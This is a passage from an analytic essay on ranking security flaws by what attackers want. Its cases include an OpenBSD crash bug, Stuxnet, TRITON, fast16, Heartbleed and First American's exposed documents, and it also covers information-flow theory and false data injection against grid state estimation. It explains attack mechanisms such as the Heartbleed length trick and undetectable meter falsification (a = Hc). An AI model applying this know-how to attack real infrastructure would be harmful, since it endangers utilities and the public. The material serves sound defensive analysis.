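But TCP's sequence numbers return to 0 after about 4.3 billion, so OpenBSD treats them as points on a circle and uses the shorter way round to decide which of two numbers comes first. Suppose the circle had only 16 numbers, the hole started at 2 and the highest acknowledged byte was 5. The number 12 is six steps before 2 and seven steps after 5, so it counts as both before the hole and after the highest acknowledged byte. OpenBSD checked that the end of an acknowledged range was plausible but did not check the start,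 so an attacker could pick a start on the far side of the circle.

The attacker needs no account to crash the machine and can crash it again after each restart. If a restart takes three minutes, 480 crashes a day would keep the machine offline. Carlini and colleagues considered this flaw the most critical they found in OpenBSD in a thousand searches, which cost under $20,000 in total. It gives an attacker none of the four capabilities in premise 2, so a ranking limited to those would put it last.

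A defender can correct this without asking what attackers want by adding "stop the service" to the list of capabilities, as CVSS and Antiproof do in their own ways. Administrator control dominates the new entry, since an administrator can switch the machine off. But dominance doesn't determine whether the crash flaw ranks above one that lets an attacker run code inside a sandbox. A company that connects all its offices through an OpenBSD firewall would probably fix the crash flaw first, while someone who runs OpenBSD on a spare laptop might not.

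### Wiping data

The ranking works much better when the saboteur wants to destroy data. An intruder in an ordinary account can usually delete only the files that account is allowed to change. Erasing a whole disk, including the operating system, normally requires administrator rights.

If a saboteur erased Harbour Hotels' server, the hotel would lose at most a day of bookings, because a cloud provider holds nightly copies of the database. To do lasting harm, the saboteur would also need the backup password, assuming it allows deletion. Persistence would help too, by giving the saboteur time to find every copy. Privilege escalation, key material and persistence are therefore valuable to this saboteur for much the same reasons as to a thief.

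A saboteur does not always need administrator rights. If the booking website's own account can delete any record in the database, a flaw in the website could be enough to let the saboteur empty the database.

### The two stages of an industrial attack

Damaging machinery through its controllers usually takes more than a break-in. *The Industrial Control System Cyber Kill Chain* (Assante and Lee, 2015) divides such an attack into an intrusion stage and an attack stage.

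The intrusion stage resembles ordinary espionage. The attackers research the plant, break into its network, set up ways to keep control and steal information. Much of what they need may be on the office network, where engineers keep documents about the plant.

In the attack stage, the attackers use that information to build an attack for one plant. They test it on similar equipment, which they may have to buy, and then deliver it. They do most of the development on their own machines, so the plant's defenders seldom see it. A long time may pass between the two stages.

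Assante and Lee point out that disrupting a control system is much easier than making the process behave in a planned way. A saboteur who wants reliable physical destruction has to manipulate the process itself, and often has to keep the operators and safety systems from reacting.

The Havex campaign shows how far apart the two stages can be. Over at least three years, its operators gathered information from thousands of industrial sites. They sent malicious email attachments, infected the websites of equipment vendors and added malware to the vendors' software installers. When Assante and Lee wrote, Havex had given its operators access at many sites, but nobody had documented an attack stage in which they used that access to cause damage.

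### Process comprehension

In their 2017 paper *On the Significance of Process Comprehension for Conducting Targeted ICS Attacks*, Green, Krotofil and Abbasi coined the term "process comprehension" for an understanding of the components and characteristics that keep an industrial process running safely. Using a small testbed built from the kind of equipment real utilities use, they studied how an attacker could acquire this understanding. In one scenario, the attacker tries to overfill a water tank while the operators' screen shows a normal level.

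A controller refers to each sensor, valve and pump by an address. The copy of its program on an engineer's laptop may include a note that a certain address belongs to valve 2. A copy taken from the controller may contain only the addresses, which makes the program extremely hard to interpret. An attacker could look for the missing information in the settings of the operators' screen, the database of past readings, network traffic and engineering diagrams, but no single source contains all of it.

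For the version of the attack that runs on the controller, Green and colleagues list three requirements:

- privileged access to the controller's software
- knowledge of the physical process
- knowledge of the controller model, and of which part of its memory corresponds to which sensor, valve or pump

Of the three requirements, only privileged access is on the short list of capabilities. An attacker who meets all three can freeze the level reading, then open the valve and start the pump with a single instruction. But a separate monitoring device on the testbed has its own level sensor, so the attacker has to deceive that device too.

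Green and colleagues think an attacker without detailed knowledge of the plant is unlikely to achieve more than disruption that the operators notice immediately. An attacker also has to study each plant separately, because two water treatment works may use the same equipment but differ in scale and layout. AI models that can interpret undocumented programs may have reduced this work since 2017, but they would still need information from the plant.

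This affects the ranking of flaws in office systems as well as in the plant. A flaw that only exposes files on an engineer's laptop would normally rank below one that gives administrator control of a controller, but a saboteur who already has that control may need the files more than any further privilege. Green and colleagues therefore advise defenders to restrict access to the documents that match addresses to equipment. They also recommend protecting services that let other programs read and change process values under readable names, because an attacker who reaches one can skip most of the matching.

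One could add "knowledge of the process" to the list of capabilities, since MITRE's catalogue already includes reconnaissance. But the value of such knowledge is specific to one plant, whereas code execution is useful on almost any computer. A diagram of one waterworks' valves is of little use at another.

### Stuxnet and TRITON

Stuxnet is the best-known attack to complete both stages. Investigators discovered the malware in 2010 and traced it to an attempt to damage the centrifuges that Iran used to enrich uranium at Natanz. *To kill a centrifuge*, a 2013 analysis by the German control-system consultant Ralph Langner, distinguishes two attacks. The earlier, more complex one aimed to damage the centrifuges' rotors through excess pressure, and the later one manipulated the rotors' speed. Langner had to combine the attack code with information about the plant's design and the enrichment process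 to work this out.

The extent of Stuxnet's damage is less certain. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, reported that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010. Centrifuges of that type often broke, but not usually in such numbers, and Albright and colleagues considered Stuxnet a possible cause.

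Assante and Lee describe the Stuxnet campaign, which may have begun in 2006 or 2007. The plant's network reportedly had no outside connection, so an infected laptop or USB stick probably carried the malware in. Investigators believe the attackers then collected data for years, until they knew the control system at least as well as the people who ran it. They built and tested the attack only after that, and delivered it as an update to copies of Stuxnet already on the network.

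Stuxnet's creators had plenty of ordinary capabilities, including several zero-days and a way to hide their software deep inside Windows. But the attack ran only when Stuxnet found a server that had specific Siemens software and was connected to certain controllers under certain conditions. Langner describes the target as unique. On other infected computers, Stuxnet's privileges could help it spread but could not damage a centrifuge. A ranking that ignores the attacker's goal would rank those privileges the same on every machine.

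In 2017, attackers reached a workstation that engineers used to program the safety controllers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia. These controllers are separate computers that shut a process down when it becomes dangerous. The attackers used the TRITON malware to try to change the controllers' programs, but some of the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down, which led to the malware's discovery. Investigators concluded that the attackers probably didn't intend the shutdown, because they already had enough access to cause one and had instead kept trying to install working code.

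Control of a safety system does little physical harm by itself, because the safety controllers have nothing to prevent while the process stays within its limits. An attacker who makes the process dangerous but leaves the safety controllers working will probably cause only a shutdown. A saboteur who wants an explosion or a toxic release therefore needs control of both the process and the safety system, just as a thief needs both an encrypted file and its key. Assante and Lee warned in 2015 that putting safety systems on the same network as ordinary operations makes it much easier to gain control of both.

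### A sabotage tool that changed calculations

SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes a sabotage tool with components from 2005. The tool altered engineering programs as the computer loaded them, so that their calculations came out wrong. SentinelOne concluded that the goal was to corrupt these calculations, not to gain unauthorised access.

Symantec's *Fast16* later confirmed that the targets included LS-DYNA and AUTODYN, two programs that simulate events such as vehicle crashes and explosions. The tampering began only in simulations of high explosives, and only when a simulated material passed a density of 30 grams per cubic centimetre. From this and other details, Symantec concluded that the attackers wanted to disrupt nuclear weapons research.

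The creators of fast16 had to keep their knowledge of the simulation software up to date. They wrote separate rules for up to ten versions of it, and apparently added the rules for one older version after those for a newer one. Symantec suggests that users may have gone back to the older version when their results looked wrong.

Even this unusual tool relied on common capabilities. It spread through weak administrator passwords, raised its privileges and installed a component in the Windows kernel. SentinelOne points out that scientists could have exposed the errors by repeating a calculation on an unaffected computer. The tool's spread through the facility made that less likely, because other computers would give the same wrong answer. Someone who looked only at how the tool gained access could easily have mistaken it for an espionage tool.

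### Ranking attackers by the requirements they can break

A defender concerned about sabotage could rank attackers by the damage they can do. *Quantifying Attacker Capability Via Model Checking Multiple Properties* (Rothstein-Morris and Sun, 2018) presents a way to do this with a model checker, which searches the states that a mathematical model of a system can reach to determine whether a stated requirement ever fails.

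Rothstein-Morris and Sun define an attacker as a set of available attacks, and compare attackers as follows:

```
capabilities(A) = the requirements that fail under at least one of A's attacks
A ranks no higher than B if capabilities(A) is contained in capabilities(B)
```

This is the same dominance comparison, but it uses the owner's requirements instead of the six aims of the water company's attackers, so it doesn't depend on what any attacker wants.

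Their example is a simplified model of one water tank in a working treatment testbed in Singapore. The controller opens the inlet valve when the level reading falls below 500, and closes it when the reading exceeds 800. There are three requirements: the real level must stay between 200 and 1,000, the real pressure must stay within its own limits, and the level and pressure readings must agree. Each attacker falsifies sensor readings in a different way:

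| Attacker | False reading | Level | Pressure | Agreement of readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surge | Reports the level as 1,200, the tank's maximum | Broken | Broken | Broken |
| Bias | Adds 200 to the level | Holds | Holds | Broken |
| Stealthy | Adds 500 to the level and adjusts the pressure to match | Broken | Broken | Holds |

The surge attacker ranks above the other two, which have no order between them.

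The results follow from the controller's rules, which open the valve only when the level reading is below 500. The real level starts at 500, and the tank loses 0.44 units per step while the valve is closed. The surge attacker's reading keeps the valve closed, so the level falls below 200 after about 682 steps, and the pressure eventually falls too low as well. The stealthy attacker has the same effect, because even an empty tank would give a false reading of 500. The bias attacker's error is smaller, so the valve reopens when the real level falls below 300, and the tank stays within its limits. But the readings disagree, which sets off an alarm.

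The bias and stealthy attackers differ in the size of the error they add as well as in stealth. If both added 500, the bias attacker would break all three requirements and the stealthy attacker only two. If both added 200, the bias attacker would break one and the stealthy attacker none. With equal errors, the stealthy attacker always ranks lower because the method counts setting off the alarm as a capability, although a saboteur would usually consider it a failure.

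Rothstein-Morris and Sun suggest selecting the attackers who can break a requirement of particular concern. For example, only the surge and stealthy attackers can make the water level unsafe. This approach is sensible, but the defender must first decide which failures matter most.

*Systematic Classification of Attackers via Bounded Model Checking* (Rothstein-Morris, Sun and Chattopadhyay, 2019) applies the idea to computer circuits. The paper calls one attacker more "capable" than another if it controls all the same components and at least one more, and more "powerful" if it can break all the same requirements and at least one more. A small example has three requirements and three components that an attacker might control, so there are eight possible attackers, including one who controls nothing. An attacker who controls one particular component can break all three requirements, and so is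 just as powerful as an attacker who controls everything.

Privilege levels measure something close to what Rothstein-Morris and colleagues call capability. A saboteur with access to one well-chosen controller may be as powerful as an administrator of the whole plant, so ranking attackers by privilege could place two equally dangerous positions far apart.

The method has practical limits. With 20 components there are more than a million possible attackers, although Rothstein-Morris and colleagues found ways to avoid checking each one separately. Their 2019 version also checks only a fixed number of steps, so with a limit of 600 it would miss the danger to the water tank, which takes about 682 steps to drain below the safe level.

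The method also depends on the list of requirements. The model checker needs no information about attackers' goals, but it can rank only the harms that the list covers. Suppose the water company lists safe levels and pressures but forgets the amount of chlorine in the water. An attacker who can change only the chlorine dose would break no requirement and would rank the same as someone who can do nothing.

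### Shared steps and different targets

A supporter of goal-agnostic ranking could reply that most saboteurs still need the common capabilities. The evidence supports this for Stuxnet, TRITON and fast16, whose creators all had to break into computers and take control of them before causing harm. Assante and Lee's intrusion stage is almost the same as an ordinary data breach.

The reply is even stronger because defenders often can't tell what an intruder wants. The Havex operators could have used their access for espionage, crime or later sabotage. Assante and Lee advise removing such intruders even when they pose no immediate danger, because lasting access lets them do more later. Closing a common route into the plant is worthwhile whichever of these the intruder intended.

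But some saboteurs can skip these steps. The OpenBSD attacker never enters the machine, and Assante and Lee note that attackers can bypass the intrusion stage when a plant connects its control equipment directly to the internet.

Saboteurs who break in share steps with other intruders, which justifies ranking the capabilities used in those steps, but not the machines they might attack. Suppose the water company has two flaws that each give administrator control, one on the accounts server and the other on the workstation from which engineers program the pumps. If both are equally easy to exploit, a ranking by capability treats them as equal. A thief who wants the customer database would prefer the accounts server, while a saboteur who wants to destroy a pump would prefer the workstation. The company can put the workstation first without guessing which attacker is more likely, but only if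 it decides that losing the pumps would be worse than losing the database. It can't get that judgement from the flaws' technical descriptions, which don't include the value of the assets.

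## Targeted data: when one record matters more than the machine

A thief who wants the water company's customer database needs administrator control of the accounts server. Other thieves can get everything they want from a flaw that shows them the records directly, without giving them control of any machine.

### 850 million documents without a login

First American, the second-largest title insurer in the United States, covers property buyers and lenders against problems with ownership. In the process it collects bank statements, tax records and Social Security numbers. By May 2019, its main repository held more than 850 million documents. Employees shared these with the parties to a sale through EaglePro, a web program that emailed each recipient a link.

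According to the New York State Department of Financial Services' *Statement of Charges and Notice of Hearing* (2020), each link to a First American document contained the document's number, and the numbers were sequential. Anyone with one link could change a digit and read somebody else's document without logging in. The flaw dated from 2014.

A ranking limited to the capabilities in premise 2 would put this flaw at the bottom, along with the similar booking flaw at Harbour Hotels. But a thief who only wanted to read First American's documents would have gained nothing more from administrator control of the repository.

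First American's own testers found the flaw in December 2018. They rated it medium severity because staff believed that EaglePro could not transmit private data. The testers had opened ten exposed documents and found nothing private. The head of the testing team then entered the flaw as "low" by mistake, which gave the company 90 days to fix it. The flaw was still open in May 2019, when a property developer who had struggled to get a response from First American told the news site KrebsOnSecurity (2019), which made it public.

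Ten documents were a poor basis for the rating. By April 2018, employees had marked 65 million of the repository's 753 million documents as private, and 30% of a random sample of the unmarked ones were private too. About 36% of all documents were therefore private, so ten documents chosen at random would include at least one private document about 99% of the time.

This was a mistake about asset value, and a technical ranking might have avoided it. Under CVSS 3.1, a remote flaw that exposes everything without a login scores 7.5. If the analyst decides the exposed data hardly matters and rates the loss of confidentiality as Low, the score drops to 5.3, which is also medium on the CVSS scale. A ranking based on how much a stranger could read would have done better than First American's staff, provided reading documents counted as a capability.

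First American exposed far more documents than are known to have been taken. In the 11 months for which it had logs, automated programs fetched more than 350,000 documents without permission. At that rate, copying the whole repository would have taken over 2,000 years, although a program fetching 100 documents a second could have done it in about 98 days. The numbers in the links contained no names, so a thief looking for one person's mortgage would have had to search for it. A link from around the right date would have narrowed the search, because the numbers ran in sequence.

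The New York charges were allegations. First American agreed to pay $1 million over them in 2023, according to the National Law Review. The US securities regulator, the SEC (2021), found that the executives responsible for First American's public statements had not known its security staff had discovered the flaw months earlier. The company paid $487,616 to settle that case without admitting or denying the findings.

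### Heartbleed and its score of 5.0

Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that became public in April 2014, also exposed data without letting an attacker run code. OpenSSL is a widely used software library that encrypts connections to websites. In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues estimate that the flaw affected between 24% and 55% of the encrypted sites among the million most popular.

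The flaw was in a feature that lets one computer check whether another is still connected:

1. One computer sends a short message and states the message's length.
2. The other computer sends the same message back.
3. OpenSSL did not check the stated length. If an attacker sent one letter and claimed that it was 65,535 letters long, the server returned the letter followed by whatever came next in its memory.

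Each reply could contain about 64 kilobytes, which might include passwords or the private key that proves the website's identity.

The version of CVSS then in use gave Heartbleed a score of 5.0. CERT CVE's *CVE-2014-0160* (2014) lists subscores of 10.0 for exploitability and only 2.9 for impact. Booth, Franklin and colleagues (2014), in *Release of NIST Interagency Report 7946, CVSS Implementation Guidance*, explain that a weakness in a single application typically counted as a "partial" loss, even if the server's main purpose was to run that application. They acknowledge that 5.0 did not accurately reflect Heartbleed's severity. Moore notes that version 3 of CVSS raised the score. The 3.1 formula gives 7.5 if the loss of confidentiality counts as High.

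The National Vulnerability Database's *CVE-2014-0160 Detail* adds a warning to the score. It tells organisations to consider what data they are protecting, because the harm from stolen keys and passwords depends on how sensitive that data is.

Heartbleed is only partly a counterexample to the ranking by capability. Key material is on the short list, so a ranking that accounted for the exposed private keys would have put Heartbleed well above the middle of the scale. The exposed keys also remained a risk after the flaw itself was fixed. Among sites still vulnerable 48 hours after the announcement, only 10% replaced their certificates (the documents that link a site to its key) within the next month. Of those, 14% kept the same private key, so anyone who had copied it could keep using it.

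Some thieves didn't need keys because the data they took was valuable in itself. CTV News reported that somebody used Heartbleed to take the social insurance numbers of about 900 taxpayers from the Canada Revenue Agency over six hours. Those numbers could be used for identity theft.

An attacker using Heartbleed could not choose which part of the server's memory came back, so the bug was much more useful to a thief who would accept any taxpayer's number than to one who wanted a particular taxpayer's. At First American, by contrast, anyone who knew a document's number could open that document directly.

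### A theft that fits the ranking better

In late September 2025, executives at many organisations received emails claiming that the sender had stolen data from their Oracle E-Business Suite, a set of programs for running a company. The sender claimed to be connected to CL0P, an established extortion brand. Charrier and colleagues found that the emails followed months of intrusions. The attacker had exploited one or both of two zero-days, CVE-2025-61882 and CVE-2025-61884, as early as 9 August, and suspicious activity dated back to 10 July.

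CVE-2025-61882 can let an attacker run code without logging in. The thieves wanted data for extortion, but they probably got it through the kind of flaw that a ranking by capability puts first. This campaign therefore supports the ranking, though First American's exposure counts against it.

Stolen data can also give attackers new capabilities. Charrier and colleagues describe a 2025 campaign in which spies linked to China went after technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code. The spies could use stolen code to find new flaws in the companies' products and then attack their customers. A flaw that exposed only one folder of source code could be more useful to them than administrator control of an ordinary office computer.

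### Gain functions

These cases suggest that a leak's value depends on what an attacker wants to know. Quantitative information flow, a branch of computer science that measures how much a system reveals about a secret, has a precise way to express this. Américo, Alvim and McIver (2018), in *An Algebraic Approach for Reasoning About Information Flow*, describe its main parts:

- x is a possible value of the secret, and π(x) is the probability that the attacker gives it before the leak. These probabilities together are the prior, π.
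- w is something the attacker could do, such as make a particular guess.
- g is the gain function, and g(w,x) is what the attacker gains from doing w if the secret is x.
- K(x,y) is the probability that the leak shows y if the secret is x. Specialists call K a channel.

In this theory, "vulnerability" means the attacker's expected gain rather than a flaw in software. An attacker who chooses the best available action has these vulnerabilities before and after the leak:

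```
Before:   V(π)   = max over w of  Σx π(x) g(w,x)
After:    V(π,K) = Σy  max over w of  Σx π(x) K(x,y) g(w,x)
Leakage          = log2 [ V(π,K) / V(π) ]
```

In the second line, the attacker can choose a different action for each thing the leak might reveal. Leakage is measured in bits, so one bit means the leak doubled the attacker's expected gain.

Suppose a hotel door has a random four-digit code and a thief gets three tries. The thief's action is a choice of three codes, which gains 1 if one of them is right and 0 otherwise. The vulnerability is 3/10,000 before any leak. If the thief sees the last digit, only 1,000 codes remain and the vulnerability rises to 3/1,000. The leak makes the thief ten times as likely to succeed, a leakage of about 3.3 bits.

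### Two random bits and three leaks

Suppose now that a secret consists of two random bits, so it is equally likely to be 00, 01, 10 or 11. Leak A shows the first bit, leak B shows the second and leak C shows both. Each attacker in the table gains 1 for a correct guess and 0 for a wrong one, so the vulnerability is the chance of guessing correctly:

| What the attacker wants to know | Before | After A | After B | After C |
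|---|---|---|---|---|
| The first bit | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| The second bit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Both bits | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Whether the bits are equal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

A and B reveal the same amount of information. But an attacker who wants the first bit learns it with certainty from A and gains nothing from B. An attacker who wants both bits does equally well with A or B, since either doubles the chance of guessing correctly. C is at least as good as A and B in every row.

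An attacker who wants to know whether the bits are equal gains nothing from A or B alone, but the two together reveal the answer. A defender who scored the leaks separately for this attacker would give each a zero, as would happen with the water company's sealed file and its key.

### When one leak is better for every attacker

C is never worse than A, because anyone who sees both bits can ignore the second. The general result, which Américo and colleagues call the Coriaceous Theorem, is that one leak is at least as useful as another for every prior and every gain function exactly when processing its output can produce the other's output. In symbols:

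```
V(π,K1) ≥ V(π,K2) for every prior π and every gain function g
        if and only if
there is a channel D such that K2(x,z) = Σy K1(x,y) D(y,z) for all x and z
```

D is the processing step. For C and A, it turns 00 and 01 into 0, and 10 and 11 into 1.

Such a D is sufficient because an attacker with K1's output can apply D to it and then do whatever an attacker with K2's output would have done. The more surprising half of the theorem is that if no D exists, some attacker strictly prefers K2. No processing of the first bit can produce the second, so by the theorem some attacker must prefer B to A. The attacker in the table who wants the second bit is one example.

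This is dominance applied to leaks, and it means some leaks can be ranked without knowing the attacker's goal. If Harbour Hotels has one flaw that exposes the entire guest database and another that exposes only guests' names, the database flaw is at least as useful to anyone who wants to read the hotel's records. First American's flaw similarly ranked at least as high as any other possible leak of the same documents. But the theorem does not establish how it ranks against a flaw that exposed only the company's payroll, unless an attacker could work out the payroll from the documents.

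The claim is limited because the theorem allows any processing, however long it takes. A website's public key determines its private key, so the theorem treats the two as equally useful, even though nobody has a practical way to calculate a large private key from the public one. A defender who applied the theorem without considering computing time would conclude that publishing the public key was as bad as publishing the private one.

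The other limit concerns leaks that are parts of a larger system. Américo and colleagues show that replacing one part with a more secure one can make the whole system leak more. Suppose each respondent to a sensitive yes-or-no survey question secretly tosses a coin, then tells the truth after heads and gives the opposite answer after tails. Either rule alone would reveal the truth to anyone who knew it was being used, but together they reveal nothing, because a "yes" is equally likely whichever answer is true.

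Now suppose the respondents answer at random after tails instead. A random answer reveals less than the opposite of the truth, so the tails case is more secure on its own. But the recorded answer is true three quarters of the time, so the questioner's chance of guessing the truth rises from 0.5 to 0.75. Ranking leaks separately is therefore not always a reliable way to choose which one to repair.

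### Capacity as an upper limit

Defenders who want a single number for each leak can calculate its capacity, which is the greatest leakage that any attacker could obtain from it. Zarrabian and Sadeghi (2024), in *An Extension of the Adversarial Threat Model in Quantitative Information Flow*, give the formula for the maximum over all priors and all gain functions without negative values:

```
capacity(K) = log2 [ Σy  max over x of K(x,y) ]

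so, for every prior π and every such gain function g:
V(π,K) ≤ 2^capacity(K) × V(π)
```

If a leak involves no randomness, the sum is the number of different outputs it can produce. A and B each have two outputs and a capacity of 1 bit, while C has four outputs and a capacity of 2 bits. An attacker who wants both bits and considers all four values equally likely gets the full capacity from each leak.

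*An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions* (Kurri, Sankar and Kosut, 2022) studies the same quantity under the name "maximal leakage". It applies when a system's designer doesn't know which fact about the secret an attacker wants, so it suits a defender who wants to avoid modelling the attacker's goals.

A small capacity can show that a leak is nearly harmless. Suppose a website leaks only whether a visitor's one guess at a random 32-bit password is right. There are two possible answers, so the capacity is 1 bit. The attacker's chance of finding the password with one further guess doubles from 1 in 4.3 billion to 2 in 4.3 billion, the largest increase the formula allows.

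A large capacity is much less informative than a small one. One Heartbleed reply could carry about 524,000 bits, so the formula allows an attacker's expected gain to grow by a factor of up to 2 to the power of 524,000, which is too large a bound to rule out anything in practice. The reply's value to the attacker depended on what happened to be in the memory.

Ranking leaks by capacity can also put them in the wrong order for a particular attacker. Suppose one flaw at Harbour Hotels shows which of 1,000 guests asked for a vegetarian breakfast, and another shows whether a certain journalist is staying there tonight. The capacities are 1,000 bits and 1 bit. A stalker who thinks there is a 50% chance that the journalist is there would know for sure after the 1-bit leak, but would learn nothing about this from the 1,000-bit leak, assuming that the list doesn't identify the guests.

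A defender also has to consider the whole attack rather than a single request. For example, the website's password check and a flaw that reveals whether the password is larger than a number the attacker chooses both have a capacity of 1 bit per answer. An attacker who uses the flaw to halve the remaining range each time knows the password after 32 answers. An attacker who makes 32 ordinary password checks and then one more guess has only a 33 in 4.3 billion chance of success. Capacity does distinguish the two attacks if the defender calculates it for all 32 answers together, which gives 32 bits for the flaw and about 5 bits for the password check.

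### Attackers who fear a wrong guess

The condition that gains cannot be negative excludes some realistic attackers. Suppose a fraudster wants to know the first of the two random bits. The fraudster gains 1 by acting on a correct guess, loses 1 by acting on a wrong guess because the police investigate, and gains 0 by doing nothing. Before the leak, a guess has an expected gain of 0, so the vulnerability is 0. After leak A, the fraudster knows the bit, so the vulnerability is 1.

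No finite multiple of 0 gives 1, so the capacity of 1 bit does not limit this fraudster's leakage. The rule for comparing leaks still works, because the fraudster can always discard information, whatever the penalty for a wrong guess. C is still at least as good as A, and A reveals nothing about the second bit. A defender can therefore rely on dominance, but not capacity, for attackers who fear being caught.

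Capacity also averages over a leak's possible outputs, so it can hide a rare but disastrous one. The password check doubles the attacker's chance on average, but an attacker who hears "yes" knows the password. Zarrabian and Sadeghi describe a stricter measure that considers only the worst output. This measure is infinite for the password check, because a "yes" rules out every other password. It gives the same score to any leak that could rule out even one value of the secret, so leaks A, B and C would tie.

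### Secrets outside the leaking system

A system can leak information about a secret it does not contain. *Compositional security and collateral leakage* (Bordenabe, McIver and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a password is a single letter, A, B or C. A user with a random password has to change it to a different one, and picks one of the other two letters at random. An attacker then learns one letter that is not the new password.

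This raises the chance of guessing the new password from 1/3 to 1/2. But the user also used the old password on Twitter and hasn't changed it there. Because the new password had to differ from the old one, the letter that the attacker saw is now twice as likely as either of the others to be the Twitter password. The chance of guessing that password also rises from 1/3 to 1/2, although the leaking program never used it. If the user had been free to keep the old password, the leak would have revealed nothing about the Twitter password.

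Bordenabe and colleagues show how to calculate an upper limit on such leakage without knowing what the other secrets are. A defender can therefore calculate the most a leak could help an attacker elsewhere, even without knowing where else its users have accounts. The limit doesn't measure how much those other secrets are worth. After the Canada Revenue Agency fixed Heartbleed, its servers worked as before, but the 900 taxpayers still had to watch for fraud at their banks.

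## Integrity attacks: when the system works but is wrong

In an integrity attack, the attacker profits by changing a record and waiting for somebody to rely on it, unlike a thief who only copies a guest list. For example, a guest at Harbour Hotels requests a $900 refund for a $90 room, and the website pays it as usual.

Neither a sanitizer nor a capability check would detect this, because only the amount is wrong. The program breaks no memory rule, and the guest gains no new ability.

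### Estimating the state of a power grid

The classic example comes from electricity grids. Control room staff can't measure the condition of a whole grid directly, so a program estimates it from meter readings. Staff use the estimate to decide, for example, whether a power station should produce more. Control rooms already test their data for errors, but Liu, Ning and Reiter showed in a 2009 conference paper how an attacker could falsify the estimate without failing the test. They extended that paper in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids* (2011).

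In the simplified model they attacked, the readings depend on the state as follows:

```
z = Hx + e
```

- x is the state, a list of n voltage angles. An angle describes how far the alternating voltage at one point lags behind the voltage at a reference point.
- z is the list of m meter readings.
- H is a matrix that converts a state into the readings it should produce. It depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines.
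- e is the list of meter errors.

The program calculates an estimate, x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz, where W gives accurate meters more weight. It then calculates the residual, z − Hx̂, the difference between the actual readings and those the estimate implies. If the residual is larger than a chosen threshold, the program concludes that some readings are bad.

Suppose identical lines join three substations, A, B and C, in a triangle. B's angle lags behind A's by x1 and C's lags by x2. With suitable units, the power on a line in megawatts (MW) equals the difference between the angles at its ends:

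```
flow from A to B = x1
flow from A to C = x2
flow from B to C = x2 − x1
```

The flows from A to B and from B to C must add up to the flow from A to C. The true flows are 30, 20 and 50 MW, but the meter between A and B wrongly reads 33, so the readings disagree by 3 MW. If all the meters have equal weight, the program spreads this difference evenly and estimates flows of 32, 19 and 51 MW. Each estimate is 1 MW away from its reading, so the size of the residual is √(1² + 1² + 1²), or about 1.7, which is below the control room's threshold of 5.

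### False readings that agree with one another

An attacker wants the line from A to C to look less heavily loaded than it is:

| Readings | A to B | B to C | A to C | Residual | Estimated flow, A to C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 33 | 20 | 50 | 1.7 | 51 |
| One meter falsified | 33 | 20 | 35 | 10.4 | 41 |
| Two meters falsified | 33 | 5 | 35 | 1.7 | 36 |

Falsifying one meter's reading makes the readings disagree by 18 MW, and the program rejects them. Subtracting 15 MW from each of two meters' readings lowers the estimate by 15 MW and leaves the residual unchanged.

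The same method works on any grid that fits the model. The attacker chooses an error c to add to the estimated state, and adds a = Hc to the readings:

```
new estimate = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀW(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
new residual = (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c)  = z − Hx̂
```

In the triangle, c is (0, −15). A stricter threshold would not help, because any threshold that rejects the false readings would also have rejected the genuine ones.

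The attacker needs access to suitable meters. Liu and colleagues proved that some undetectable attack exists whenever an attacker controls more than m − n meters, regardless of which ones. In the triangle, m − n is 1, so any two meters are enough. In a standard test grid with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, an attacker must control roughly 820 of them for this guarantee to hold. But an attacker who could choose the meters usually needed only 10 to change one part of the estimate by a chosen amount.

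The attacker also has to know H, which changes whenever maintenance or a breakdown alters the grid. Suppose engineers adjust the line from B to C so that it carries half as much power for the same difference in angle. Even if the readings are otherwise perfect, an attacker who still subtracts 15 from both meters produces a residual of about 6.1 and fails the test. Liu and colleagues considered both requirements hard to meet, since companies guard their control centres and many of their meters. Later researchers have designed "blind" attacks that need little or no knowledge of the grid's layout, according to *Cyber-physical attack detection approaches in the wide-area measurement system* (2026).

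Dominance ranks some attackers even when their goals are unknown, but it does not rank the false estimates they can create. An attacker who controls all of another's meters and more, and who knows at least as much about the grid, can create every false estimate the other can.

### What the operator does with a wrong estimate

Suppose the line from A to C can safely carry 60 MW and really carries 50. The effect of an error depends on how the control room responds:

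| Error in the estimate | Estimated flow | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| +5 MW | 56 MW | None | Nothing changes |
| +15 MW | 66 MW | Runs a more expensive power station near C | Higher costs |
| −15 MW | 36 MW | Sends 20 MW more along the line | The line carries 70 MW, 10 above its limit |

The last two attacks require the same meters, the same knowledge and changes of the same size, so we can't use technical facts to rank one above the other. The owner of the power station near C would profit from the first, while a saboteur would prefer the second. *Smart False Data Injection attacks against State Estimation in Power Grid* (2018) mentions that an attacker could also make money by bidding in the electricity market while falsifying the estimate.

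Attackers who want a particular result have to predict the operator's response too. In *Vulnerability Analysis and Consequences of False Data Injection Attack*, Liang, Sankar and Kosut (2015) set this up as one optimization problem inside another. The outer problem is to find the false data that would put the most power on a chosen line, within limits on the attack's size and on how far electricity demand may appear to shift. The inner problem is the operator's calculation of how much each power station should produce. In simulations on a more realistic model of the grid, they found that moderate false shifts in demand could overload lines if the attacker chose the right part of the grid.

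Liu and colleagues point out that even a mathematically perfect attack could achieve nothing if experienced staff notice something odd, which they might. But detection does not always remove the danger, because if the control room discards the false readings, it may be unable to estimate the state of part of the grid, which leaves that part more exposed to a physical attack.

Better estimation also reduces the harm, but how much depends on the circumstances. *Cyber-Resilient System Identification for Power Grid through Bayesian Integration* (2025) presents a method that cut the estimation error under such attacks by more than 70% on test grids. A 70% cut would reduce the 15 MW error in the triangle to 4.5 MW. An error that small would hardly matter if the line carried 50 MW, but it would still hide an overload if the line carried 62 MW.

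### Fraud with valid permissions

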